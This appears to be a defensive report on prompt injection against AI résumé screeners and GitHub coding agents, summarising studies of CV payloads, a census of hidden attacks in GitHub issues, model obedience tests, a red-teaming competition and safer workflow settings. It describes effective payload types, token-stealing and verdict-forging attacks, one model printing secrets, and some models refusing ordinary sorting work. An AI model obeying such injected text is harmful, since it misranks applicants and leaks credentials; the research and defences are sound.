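Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, measured how self-praise or a command in a CV affects a model's ranking of candidates. They gave a model an advertisement for an IT support specialist and ten synthetic CVs, and asked it to rank the candidates from 1 to 10. Then they added one sentence to one CV and asked again. The sentence either praised the candidate as exceptionally well qualified or commanded the model to place the candidate above all others, whatever the CV contained.

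In one version of the test, all ten candidates had five years of experience, the minimum in the advertisement. In the other, half of them had ten years instead. The researchers used two models, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and ran 100 rounds of each test with a single altered CV, shuffling the CVs each time. The table gives the average number of places the altered CV gained.

| Whose CV has the sentence | DeepSeek, praise | DeepSeek, command | GPT-4o mini, praise | GPT-4o mini, command |
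|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal candidates | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| A ten-year candidate in the mixed pool | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| A five-year candidate in the mixed pool | 3.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

If ten equal candidates compete for three interviews, each has an average rank of 5.5. Adding the one-sentence command to a candidate's CV moves them up 4.1 places with DeepSeek, out of a possible 4.5. Their average rank becomes 1.4, which almost always means an interview. With GPT-4o mini, the command moves the candidate to 3.1, on the edge of the shortlist. Praise alone helps as much as the command with DeepSeek, but with GPT-4o mini it moves the candidate only to 4.9, which probably means no interview.

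In the mixed pool, the command can move a weaker candidate above stronger ones. If DeepSeek ranked purely by experience, the five-year candidates would hold places 6 to 10, averaging 8. The command raises one of them by 6.5 places, to about 1.5, ahead of nearly everyone with twice the experience. Even if every such candidate had started in last place, their average finish would be 3.5, ahead of at least half of the stronger group.

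Baxi and colleagues conclude that weaker candidates can "occasionally" outrank stronger ones, especially near the cut-off for a shortlist. That matches their results for GPT-4o mini, but the command had a much worse effect on DeepSeek. Praise affected DeepSeek more erratically. It raised a five-year candidate in only 41% of rounds, but the average gain over all rounds was 3.0 places, so when it worked, it must have moved the candidate up by at least seven places on average, into the top three.

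They also conclude that injection works less well when the candidates differ in quality. This holds for three of the four combinations of model and sentence. The exception is DeepSeek with the command, where the average gain across both groups in the mixed pool was 4.2 places, slightly more than among equal candidates, because the weaker candidates had further to climb.

The gain shrinks as more applicants use the same sentence. In the pool of equal candidates, DeepSeek's average gain fell steadily and was close to zero once about eight of the ten CVs contained the sentence. GPT-4o mini showed the same decline for the command, while praise had little effect on the model however many CVs included it.

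Much of this decline follows from simple arithmetic. If *k* of the ten candidates add the sentence and take the top *k* places, their average place is (*k* + 1)/2. The average place of all ten is 5.5, so the average gain is 5.5 − (*k* + 1)/2, or (10 − *k*)/2. A single candidate gains 4.5 places, five candidates gain 2.5 on average, and if all ten add the sentence, the average gain is zero.

One candidate can rise only if another falls, so these gains push other applicants down the ranking. In the same extreme case, each candidate without the sentence drops *k*/2 places. As more applicants add the sentence, each gains less from it, and those who leave it out fall further. Baxi and colleagues did not measure this effect on the other candidates. Zhang and colleagues estimate that only about 1% of CVs currently contain hidden payloads, so an applicant who adds one in a pool of ten will usually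 be the only one to do so, which is when the gain is largest.

The experiment covers one job, one CV template and two fixed sentences, and it measures quality only in years of experience. The model read all ten CVs in a single prompt, so a payload could refer to the other applicants. Many screening agents score each CV separately, in which case an applicant could only try to raise their own score.

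### Which payloads raise a rating

Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, tested models that rated each candidate separately. The researchers drew 150 pairs at random, each made up of a real LinkedIn profile and a real job advertisement. For each pair, a model rated the candidate as not a match, a potential match or a strong match. An attack succeeded if it raised the rating above the one the same model gave the unaltered profile.

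The researchers compared four payloads. The first was a one-sentence instruction to rate the candidate highly. The second was invented work experience that fit the advertisement, and the third was a list of keywords from it. The fourth targeted the job description instead of the candidate, with false notices that the employer had relaxed the requirements and now welcomed applicants of any background. The table gives success rates without any added defence, averaged over the places where the researchers inserted each payload. "High" and "minimal" refer to how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

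| Model | Instruction | Invented experience | Keywords | Relaxed requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, thinking | 23% | 33% | 14% | 68% |
| Qwen3 8B, not thinking | 33% | 46% | 23% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 27% | 9% | 49% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 30% | 38% | 19% | 53% |
| GPT OSS 120B, low | 16% | 21% | 9% | 74% |
| GPT OSS 120B, high | 12% | 29% | 7% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39% | 29% | 14% | 33% |
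| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 19% | 8% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 13% | 40% | 7% | 98% |
| GPT-5 mini, high | 21% | 17% | 9% | 38% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal | 92% | 97% | 94% | 96% |
| GPT-5, minimal | 83% | 100% | 82% | 100% |

The two minimal settings differ so much from the other ten that including them would distort any average. Across those ten, the false notices succeeded in 61% of attempts, invented experience in 30%, the instruction in 21% and keywords in 12%. Invented experience beat the plain instruction in ten of the twelve settings, so an operator who worries only about commands in CVs overlooks what was often the stronger attack. Keywords did poorly, as expected when a model reads the whole profile without a keyword-matching step first.

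However, the comparison is not entirely fair. The false notices were much longer than the single instruction, and some included commands to rate every applicant as a strong match. Part of their success may therefore come from repeated commands rather than the changed requirements. The keyword payload included mark-up for hiding text and a label identifying the skills as hidden, which could have helped a model recognise the manipulation. Keywords hidden in a PDF would not have that label, so 12% may understate their effect.

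Mu and colleagues suggest that the minimal settings were so weak because OpenAI trained GPT-5 for safety by judging how harmful its output was. A rating looks harmless, so this training wouldn't teach the model to refuse. But GPT-5 mini with high reasoning had the lowest average rate of all twelve settings, so training alone can't be the explanation. The amount of reasoning made a far greater difference, at least for this model. An operator who turns reasoning down to save money on thousands of CVs may lose much of the model's resistance.

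The payload's position mattered less. The researchers placed it at the start or end of the profile's "About" section, at the end of the whole CV, or in a metadata field such as the candidate's name or current job. Excluding the two minimal settings, the average success rate ranged from 24.3% at the end of the "About" section to 35.5% in metadata, so no position was safe for an operator to leave unchecked. Mu and colleagues name metadata as the weakest point when reporting their results, but the end of the CV when discussing them. In their figures, the rate was highest in metadata for six of the twelve settings and at the end of the CV for four.

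Some of the upgraded candidates may have been borderline cases, which are easier to upgrade. To test this, three people with experience of technical hiring rated 61 pairs, and all three rejected the candidate in 19 of them. Without an attack, the models wrongly rated about 5% of those candidates as at least a potential match. Under attack, they raised the rating in 42% of cases. The sample is small, but it shows that payloads can also promote candidates whom all three reviewers rejected.

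Even without a payload, many ratings depended on which model was used. On 463 pairs, one model accepted 80% of candidates and another accepted 20%. All three models compared gave the same rating in only about a fifth of cases.

### Models that prefer their own writing

The choice of model also matters for applicants who use AI to write their CVs. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that models prefer CV text they generated to text that people wrote about the same candidate. This preference can influence screening without any attack, since the applicant hides nothing and may not know which model the employer uses.

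The researchers took 2,245 CVs that people had written before language models came into wide use. They removed the short summary at the top of each CV and had a model write a new one from the rest. The same model then saw both summaries of the same career, in random order and without the rest of the CV, and chose the one it judged stronger.

The researchers measured bias as the probability that the model chooses its own summary minus the probability that it chooses the other, or 2*p* − 1 if the first probability is *p*. For the larger models, the bias ranged from 67% to 82% after the researchers allowed for differences in writing quality, which means that the models chose their own text in about 84% to 91% of pairs. Robert H. Smith School of Business' *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds* (2026), a university summary of the study, calls the bias figures "self-preference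 rates", which readers could mistake for the share of pairs and so underestimate the effect.

Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified candidates who had written their own CVs. If a candidate with a self-written CV had a 20% chance, an equally qualified candidate who used the employer's model would have roughly a 25% to 32% chance. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting, and smaller in agriculture and the arts.

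Some of this preference may be for polished writing rather than for the model's own style. The researchers controlled for measurable features such as length, tone and word choice, and had 18 people judge a sample of the pairs without knowing who had written what. These checks reduce the influence of quality but can't remove it, because nobody can measure the quality of a summary directly.

Comparisons between models suggest a broader preference for AI-written text. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 did not consistently favour their own summaries over those of other models. DeepSeek-V3 did, with a bias of 69% against Llama's summaries and 28% against GPT-4o's. An applicant may therefore gain a good deal by using any capable model, and often little more by trying to match the employer's. The study tested models from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

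A rewritten summary is also much harder to object to than the sentence Baxi and colleagues added. Applicants have always been free to get help with their writing, and hidden-text detectors will find nothing in the file.

### Screening agents with tools

In all these studies, the model could only return a choice, a rating or a ranking. An employer may also let the agent answer applicants, arrange interviews or look candidates up online. Mu and colleagues say that tool integrations, linked files, images and forms need separate study as channels. An operator can estimate what a payload in a CV could reach by applying David C's rule and assuming that the applicant can use each tool directly. Most of the results in the table are inferred from what the tools do. Only the last row is based on tests and incidents, all of which involved coding agents.

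| Tool | What a payload could make the agent do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Forward other applicants' messages, or write to people in the employer's name | Inference |
| Calendar | Book an interview, or copy private details into an invitation to an outside address | Inference |
| Applicant database | Read or change other candidates' records | Inference |
| Web search | Open a page that contains a second payload, or send data out in a web address | Inference |
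| Review of a code sample | Run hostile code, or load a hostile configuration file | Tests and incidents with coding agents |

The combination of tools matters more than any single one. An agent that can read the applicant database but cannot contact anyone has no obvious way to send records to an attacker. If it also has a mailbox, it meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft, and any applicant could potentially get it to send out every CV in the database. This would mostly harm the other applicants, who gave the employer their addresses, career histories and perhaps salary expectations, and have no say in how it protects that information.

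Write access to the database allows a delayed attack. An agent that records its impressions of each candidate could copy a payload from the CV into its notes. In a later run that reads those notes, the payload would appear to be the employer's own material, even if someone had since deleted the CV. RyotaK's attack on Claude Code likewise used one run to prepare an attack on the next.

If a screening agent can search the web, people other than the applicant can attack it. Anyone can publish a page about the applicant, including a rival who wants the agent to reject them. The applicant can also change a personal website after the employer has checked the CV for hidden text, so that the agent reads something nobody has examined.

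Giving the agent a mailbox would also let applicants test their payloads, which they normally can't do. If the agent sends its own invitations and rejections, the reply shows whether the payload worked. Someone could apply repeatedly under invented names, change the wording each time and use the most successful version in a real application.

An agent that reviews a candidate's code sample is a coding agent, so attacks on coding agents apply to it with little change. The sample can include a configuration file, such as CLAUDE.md, with instructions to overlook the candidate's mistakes. If the agent runs the sample's tests, it executes whatever the candidate wrote. Zhu and colleagues found that running tests was the most dangerous of the tasks they compared. A hiring team that adds code review to its screening agent therefore needs the protections of a software project, even though it may think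 of the agent as a CV reader.

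## How often attacks are tried and how often models obey

Researchers staged most of the attacks described so far against targets they expected to be weak. Recent counts from real GitHub issues and CVs give a better idea of how often people attempt such attacks.

### Hidden text addressed to AI on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI agents. About 95 million of these were the complete set of public issues and pull requests opened between June and September 2026. The rest, which included comments, went back to August 2025 and came from GH Archive, a public log of GitHub activity that is now very incomplete.

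A search for typical injection phrases in one month of material produced 123 candidates, but 116 were false alarms, many of them from people discussing or testing prompt injection. Nakibly and Babo therefore searched for hidden text instead, which on these pages meant HTML comments. After they removed routine bot markers, 4.9 million items (3.4%) still contained hidden text. A fast model picked out 34,448 that might address an agent, and a stronger model kept 13,141 of those. In 7,890 of them, all the hidden text came from the project's own template for new issues or pull requests, which GitHub copies into every item. Reviewers checked the remaining 5,251 by hand and accepted 2,281, from 435 repositories.

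| What the hidden text does | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates a project's own agents | 1,519 | An agent notes that it has taken an issue, so that other agents leave it alone |
| Steers what an AI writes | 374 | A request that the AI reviewer write in Japanese |
| Restricts or exposes agents | 345 | A notice telling agents not to fill in the section meant for a person |
| Attacks someone else's agent | 43 | A false note telling the issue-sorting agent that the issue has already passed review |

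Most of this text is harmless because HTML comments are a convenient place to leave messages for software without cluttering the page for people. Project insiders wrote 94% of the coordination notes, and the projects' own bots wrote another 3%. The overall rate rose from 7.0 findings per million new issues and pull requests in June to 15.4 in September, but the growth came from projects coordinating their agents. There were 15 attacks in June, 11 of them from a single account, followed by 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September.

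The coordination notes create a new opening for attackers, since anyone who can comment can type the same note. Nakibly and Babo found 47 notes that recorded an approval, readiness to merge or a skipped check. They saw no attacker copy a note that a project used, and they did not test whether the projects' software checks who wrote a note.

The 43 attacks amount to about one in 3.3 million items. Attackers sought the agent's secrets in 19 of them, tried to make the agent do a side job in 16, and tried to forge a verdict in 8. One attempted theft was an ordinary-looking bug report to Google's Gemini CLI project. Hidden instructions in it addressed the project's duplicate-finding agent by name and told it to store the job's GitHub token, in disguised form, where a later step might publish it. In a much smaller project, a feature request for a Discord game bot included a secret award of a million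 points to the requester.

Eleven of the 16 side jobs were the same bait issue, which one account posted in its own repositories to make visiting agents star and follow it. Of the remaining 32 attacks, 24 addressed a particular agent that the project ran, usually one that sorts issues. Nineteen had targets belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine named the agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently read the workflow first. Some attackers were probably security researchers hoping for a bounty, since six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that a payload ran. The agent's owner can't tell whether an attacker is a researcher, and those services can receive real secrets too.

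A stronger classifier would not have found these attacks on its own. Reviewers checked by hand 1,019 items that the second model had labelled as attacks, and only 32 were real. Another 11 real attacks were among the items it had labelled as mere steering. A project that sets up a similar alarm should expect nearly all its alerts to be false.

The count is also a minimum, because it leaves out visible payloads, including those in titles, and all payloads in code, commit messages and agent configuration files. Khan's test on Cline used an issue title, and in GitInject the configuration file was the most reliable route. Nobody has yet counted how often outsiders try either route.

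### The same attacks on five current models

Nakibly and Babo then gave each of the 43 items to five models, with a short prompt telling the model to act as the kind of agent the attack targeted. The model could ask to run a command, read a file, add labels or post a comment, but the tools were mock-ups, so the researchers only recorded each request. They also ran every item with the HTML comments removed, and counted a model as obeying only if it took the attacker's action when the comments were present and not when they were removed.

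| Model | Obeyed, of 43 | Returned no answer | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |

Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, obeyed eight of the attacks (19%), one of them only partly. It followed four of the eight that forged a verdict and four of the 19 that tried to obtain secrets. In one case it contacted the attacker's address and printed environment variables. Seven of the eight successful attacks were against issue-sorting agents, which is a concern because a small, cheap model is the natural choice for a job that runs on every new issue.

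The larger Claude models sometimes resisted the attack by refusing to answer. Opus gave no answer in 22 runs and Sonnet in 16, which would have left the issue unsorted. Six of Opus's refusals and four of Sonnet's persisted after the researchers removed the hidden text, apparently because the visible text was enough to trigger them. An outsider could perhaps exploit this to keep a report out of the queue. Terra answered every time, which is good for the task, but it mentioned the injection in only three runs, so a maintainer who relied on its output would rarely learn that someone had attacked the project.

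Each model gave one response per item, so attacks that needed several steps were scored only on the first. The prompts only approximated those of the real projects, whose harnesses may be safer or weaker. If the 43 attacks were independent trials, a model that resisted them all could still plausibly have a true rate of obeying of 8%. The attacks were less varied than that, because eleven were copies of one bait. No one revised a payload after it failed.

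### Hidden text in real CVs

Applicants try to steer screening agents far more often. Zhang and colleagues examined 196,682 CVs from hireEZ. A detector flagged 2,030 of them for containing text that was invisible to people and seemed deliberate.

| Set of CVs | Period | CVs | Flagged | Data injection, share of flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant-matching product | July 2024 to November 2025 | 83,277 | 1.19% | 90.5% |
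| Applicant tracking systems | July 2019 to December 2025 | 113,405 | 0.91% | 95.7% |

Combining these figures gives about 140 CVs with a hidden command, or roughly one in 1,400. Around 60% of those commands combined several tricks. The researchers found no machine-optimised payloads, which are common in academic work and consist of odd-looking text that a program tunes against a particular model. Hidden skills were the most common kind of data injection.

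In the longer series, the flagged share stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and had fallen back to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. In the applicant-matching set, it fell from around 1.5% to about 1.0%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants became more cautious as employers became aware of the tactic, though they have no direct evidence of applicants' motives.

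The estimated number of such CVs still went up. In *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, a Duke University article about the study, Kingery (2026) reports a sevenfold rise between July 2024 and November 2025 and describes the trend as accelerating quickly. But if the share fell by a third while the number rose sevenfold, the total number of CVs must have grown about tenfold. The rise therefore reflects growth in the product's use more than a spread of the practice. Kingery also describes the payloads as hidden instructions, although over 90% of them are not. Tianlong Chen, a co-author of the study, cautions in the article that some applicants may have used a template without knowing that it contained hidden text.

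Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a conservative lower bound, but their own checks do not quite support this. They estimate that 86.1% of the CVs their detector flags contain a deliberate payload. That is about 1,750 of the 2,030 flagged CVs, or 0.89% of all the CVs they examined. The true share exceeds 1% only if the detector missed enough payloads to make up the difference.

The researchers ran a second detector on 62,029 of the CVs and found 41 real payloads that the first had missed, compared with roughly 110 false alarms from the first. They then read 100 of the 61,151 CVs that both detectors had passed and found nothing hidden. That sample is too small to rule out the roughly 70 further misses, or one in 900 passed CVs, that would balance the false alarms. Even if both detectors had missed a payload in 1% of CVs, which would roughly double the estimate, a sample of 100 would contain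 none more than a third of the time. "About 1%" is therefore a fair summary of the evidence, but the checks don't justify saying "at least 1%".

### Why surveys give much higher figures

Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025) reports that 41% of 1,200 US job seekers admitted to using prompt injections, which it describes as hidden text designed to bypass AI filters. Of the others, 52% said they were considering it. But Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, estimates that only 1% of the CVs it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report.

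Part of the gap arises because the survey counted people and the other figure counts CVs. Someone who hid text in only one of fifty applications still counts as a "yes" in the survey. But this can't explain the whole gap. If 41% of applicants hide text and everyone sends the same number of applications, a 1% share of CVs would mean that those applicants hide text, on average, in only about one application in 41. Most people who have made such a CV would surely send it more often than that.

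The survey's wording probably matters more. A respondent could easily take "hidden text designed to bypass AI filters" to include ordinary keywords copied from the advertisement and left in plain view. The announcement gives neither the exact question nor the method of finding respondents. Detectors also miss some payloads, but they would have to miss nearly all of them to explain most of the gap between 1% and 41%.

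In the same survey, 22% of hiring managers said they had caught applicants hiding prompt injections in CVs. That fits the low count, because if 1% of CVs contained an injection, a manager who thoroughly checked just 25 would have a 22% chance of finding at least one.

ManpowerGroup, a large staffing firm, told the New York Times that it detects hidden text in around 100,000 CVs a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. At hireEZ, the first, purely visual stage of the detector flagged only about 2% of CVs. ManpowerGroup may be counting all hidden text, including harmless text left by templates and file conversion, and its applicants may differ from hireEZ's. Employers should plan using counts of CVs and treat the survey as a sign of how many people might be willing to try.

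None of these sources measures whether the trick gets people interviews. The Star quotes a graduate who got one interview from about 60 applications with her normal CV and six from about 30 after adding hidden prompts. Her experience is suggestive, but applicants for whom the trick did nothing are less likely to appear in a news story.

### What training against injection buys

Vendors train models to resist injected commands, and a public competition provides the best evidence of how well this training works against persistent attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the three-week event, in which 464 participants attacked 13 models for $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the competition with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security.

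The organisers built 41 scenarios. In 18 the agent used tools such as email or shopping services, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots. Each scenario gave the attacker one place to insert text, such as a pull request description. Participants could read the conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action they had to cause. To win, they usually also had to keep the agent's final answer from revealing the attack to the user.

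Excluding duplicates, 8,648 of 271,588 attempts succeeded (3.2%). The table gives success rates for five of the models, and its last column shows how many attempts an attacker would need for an even chance of at least one success. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Attempts for an even chance |
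|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | about 140 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | about 70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | about 53 |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% | about 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | about 8 |

The gap between the best and worst model is seventeenfold, so the choice of model matters a lot. General ability explains little of the gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 score about the same on a test of graduate-level science, and across all the models, the link between scores on that test and resistance was weak and could be due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the model family and its training matter more. They infer this from differences between vendors, because the competition did not compare one model with and without such training. Special training does not guarantee resistance either. SecAlign 70B, which Meta built to withstand injection, belongs to the group of downloadable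 models that the researchers describe as generally less robust.

Newer versions of a model can be much better at resisting attacks. When the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. All the models in the competition date from 2025 and most ran with reasoning switched off, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how the models an operator would choose today would perform.

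Coding scenarios had the lowest success rate, 2.5%, compared with 4.8% for tool use. The headline rates understate the risk for an agent that runs unattended because they exclude successful attacks that the agent revealed in its final answer. If the agent has already sent out a key, mentioning it afterwards makes little difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did so in 1% to 3%.

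Participants kept finding successful attacks to the end, and for every model the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. One template, which told the model that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, whereas none of those that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. An attacker who doesn't know which model a project uses would therefore do best to practise on the strongest one.

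For the same reason, a good score against a fixed list of old attacks is weak evidence. Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers who adapted to the defences got past several with reported attack success rates of zero. In an earlier competition, Zou, Lin and colleagues collected 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, and over 60,000 succeeded. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, they report that a benchmark built from these attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against every agent they tested. The competition's average success rate was only about 3% because it included all the failed attempts. CAISI, the American institute that took part, notes in its post *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that real attackers keep looking for new attacks and fit them to particular targets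 and defences.

### When rare attacks and low success rates still matter

A rate of one attack per 3.3 million items is negligible for most projects. If attackers chose targets at random, a project that receives a thousand issues and pull requests a year would be attacked less than once every three thousand years on average. But attackers prefer well-known projects with public agents. Google's Gemini CLI project appears four times in the census between March and August 2026, and Microsoft's agent-framework project appears three times in July. If each of the four attacks on Gemini CLI had the 19% chance of success that Luna's results suggest, there was a 56% chance that at least one succeeded. The project's actual agent may have been more or less secure than this estimate assumes.

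An attacker on GitHub can also make most of the attempts in private. Daelman and Khan both tested their payloads on copies of the target repository, and anyone can do the same with a public workflow file and a paid account for the model. The maintainers see only the issue that the attacker posts once the payload works. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, the attacker then needs only enough time and money to keep trying, provided that the scenario can be broken at all. In the competition, no attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 24 of 37 scenarios, so some tasks may be much harder to attack than one would expect from the average success rate.

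Rewording a payload helps an attacker more than repeating it, because GitInject's repeated runs on GitHub always gave the same result. A single successful attack can also cause damage well beyond the project, as it did at Cline.

Screening agents routinely face attempts. If 1% of CVs contain hidden text, an opening with 300 applicants will attract about three of them, and the chance that it attracts none is about 5%. If the employer interviews ten people and the hidden text lifts all three into the top ten, 1% of applicants will make up 30% of the shortlist. That is the extreme case, but it shows why an employer can't dismiss a 1% rate. Applicants usually can't test their hidden text beforehand, as an attacker on GitHub can test an attack, but they can send the same file to dozens of employers and need only one of them to run a model that obeys it.

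## Setting triggers, tokens and trusted files for a coding agent

An operator can limit most of these attacks in the workflow file and the project's settings, before the model reads anything. It makes sense to start by restricting who can trigger the agent, then reduce the tokens it holds and the files it trusts.

### Who may start the agent

An operator can let anyone start the agent, let only known contributors start it, or have a maintainer approve each run. An agent that sorts new issues isn't much use unless strangers can start it, but one that reviews pull requests can often wait for a maintainer's approval.

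By default, Anthropic's and OpenAI's actions run only for users with write access. Daelman says the `allow-users` setting can open Codex to everyone, as `allowed_non_write_users` can for Claude. Operators who copy an example workflow should check it for both settings.

To admit known contributors, a workflow can check the label that GitHub gives each author, such as owner, member or contributor. Nakibly and Babo point out that GitHub labels members of an organisation as contributors if they keep their membership private. A filter that admits only members therefore turns those people away, and extending it to contributors also lets in outsiders who have had a change accepted before. A list of named accounts avoids both problems, but someone has to keep it up to date.

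The check must also establish the account's real permissions. Code published by Tenki, a company that sells a code reviewer, shows the gap that RyotaK found: Claude Code Action accepted any account whose name ended in GitHub's bot suffix. Yet two months before RyotaK's report, Anthropic's *Security* page for the action already said that Apps and bots could not start it by default, so an operator should test such a default from an outside account. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk* reports that Anthropic knew of attackers using some variants of these flaws before they became public.

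GitHub can also hold an outsider's run until a maintainer approves it. Until then, the agent can't leak a secret, write a misleading review or spend money. But Isbarov and colleagues note that approval doesn't constrain the agent once it starts. The maintainer therefore has to read the contribution before approving the run, including its raw text and any configuration files, which takes up some of the time the agent was meant to save. GitHub now holds some suspicious runs automatically, and TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* advises maintainers to escalate unclear cases instead of approving them to clear the queue.

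Approval should cover only the text that existed when the maintainer gave it. A flaw in version 1.0.185 of Anthropic's Claude Code Action broke this rule, and Anthropic rated its severity 7.5 out of 10, according to CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run*.

### Which event starts the run

The `pull_request` trigger withholds secrets from runs that come from forks, so an agent in those runs has no API key to call its model with. Operators who want automatic reviews of outside contributions therefore use `pull_request_target`, which supplies the secrets.

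By default, `pull_request_target` is safer than its reputation suggests. GitHub takes both the workflow file and the checked-out files from the project's default branch, so none of the outsider's code runs. The danger comes when the operator tells the checkout to fetch the contribution instead, and a later step builds or tests it. The outsider's code then runs with the project's secrets. GitHub calls this a "pwn request" and has made it harder in three ways:

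- Since 8 December 2025, `pull_request_target` has always used the default branch, whichever branch the pull request targets. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) explains that this keeps outdated workflows on other branches from running.
- In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released version 7 of its checkout action, which refuses to fetch a fork's pull request code in these runs. The operator can override this with `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout`.
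- GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announces that GitHub will block the event in public repositories from that date unless a policy explicitly allows it. GitHub had first planned this for 2 November. Private repositories are unaffected.

All three protect against running an outsider's code. GitHub considers a workflow safe if it only inspects the checked-out code as data and never executes it. An agent that reads a contribution without running it would meet that standard, but an attacker can still steer the agent through what it reads. The checkout protection also doesn't cover code that a workflow fetches with other commands, or workflows that start when someone comments on an issue.

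If a project needs automatic reviews of strangers' pull requests, the best arrangement is probably the `pull_request_target` event with the default checkout. The agent can then read the changes as a diff, a list of added and removed lines, while the files on disk remain the project's own. From December, a public project will need a policy that allows this event.

Administrators can set such rules centrally. GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* describes actor rules, which control who can trigger workflows, and event rules, which control which events can. These rules override a badly configured workflow file. By default, everyone with write access can trigger workflows, but an actor rule can limit triggering to some of them. Before a rule takes effect, administrators can use a trial mode to see which runs it would block.

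### What the token and secrets can reach

The workflow should state the token's permissions explicitly. In Nakibly and Babo's example, an agent that labels issues or finds duplicates needs to read issues and add labels, but not to push code, edit workflows or merge pull requests. Even a narrow token can do harm, since RyotaK's attack took over a project with a token that could only change issues.

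A case from May 2025 shows the risk of a broader credential. Invariant Labs, a security company, reported an attack on agents connected to GitHub's MCP server, which lets them fetch issues and other content on demand. The server uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting assistants to outside tools. According to Nakibly and Babo's summary, an agent that read a malicious issue in a public repository could leak private repositories.

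The attacker only needed to open an issue in the public repository, because the agent's credential covered the private repositories too. If it had covered only the public repository, the issue might still have steered the agent, but the agent would have had no private code to leak.

Unlike the token that GitHub issues to each job, a developer's personal access token may cover every repository the developer can open, and it still works after the job ends. Because it stays the same from run to run, an attacker may also recover it a piece at a time. Using the job's token is less convenient, since an agent that works across several repositories will need separate access arrangements for each.

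Cloud and publishing credentials should stay out of any job that an outsider can trigger. The model's API key is harder to remove because the agent needs it to run. If the agent has its own key, with a spending limit, the operator can at least revoke it without stopping other work. A separate key would also limit the damage from an attack that Isbarov and colleagues propose but did not test, in which someone submits forbidden material in pull requests until the model's provider suspends the project's key.

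The attack on Cline reached its publishing credentials through the shared cache. GitHub now makes that cache read-only for `pull_request_target` runs, but Cline's agent started when someone opened an issue, so operators of issue-sorting agents should check whether their own jobs can still write to the cache. Daelman recommends using GitHub's option to accept tokens only from certain network addresses, in case they leak.

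### The credential that the checkout leaves behind

The standard checkout action uses the job's token to download the project. By default, it also saves the token in a file on the runner's disk so that later steps can use it. The action encodes the token, but anyone who can read the file can decode it. In GitInject, a pull request description got GPT-4o mini to read this file and publish the token in a comment.

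Setting `persist-credentials: false` on the checkout step prevents this. It takes one line, and in GitInject's tests it did not reduce the useful work done. Any later step that pushes changes needs another way to get a credential. Google's example workflow already had the setting when Isbarov and colleagues examined it, but the examples for Claude, Codex and Cline did not. The setting has no effect on API keys, which the checkout action never handles.

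### Configuration files from the protected branch

The harness should load agent configuration files only from the project's protected branch, which outsiders cannot change without a maintainer. The default checkout under `pull_request_target` does this. If the agent needs the contribution's full files, the workflow can put them in a subfolder rather than the main folder, where the harness looks for guidance, and tell the agent to treat them as material to read. The operator should then check that the harness doesn't also load configuration files from the subfolder.

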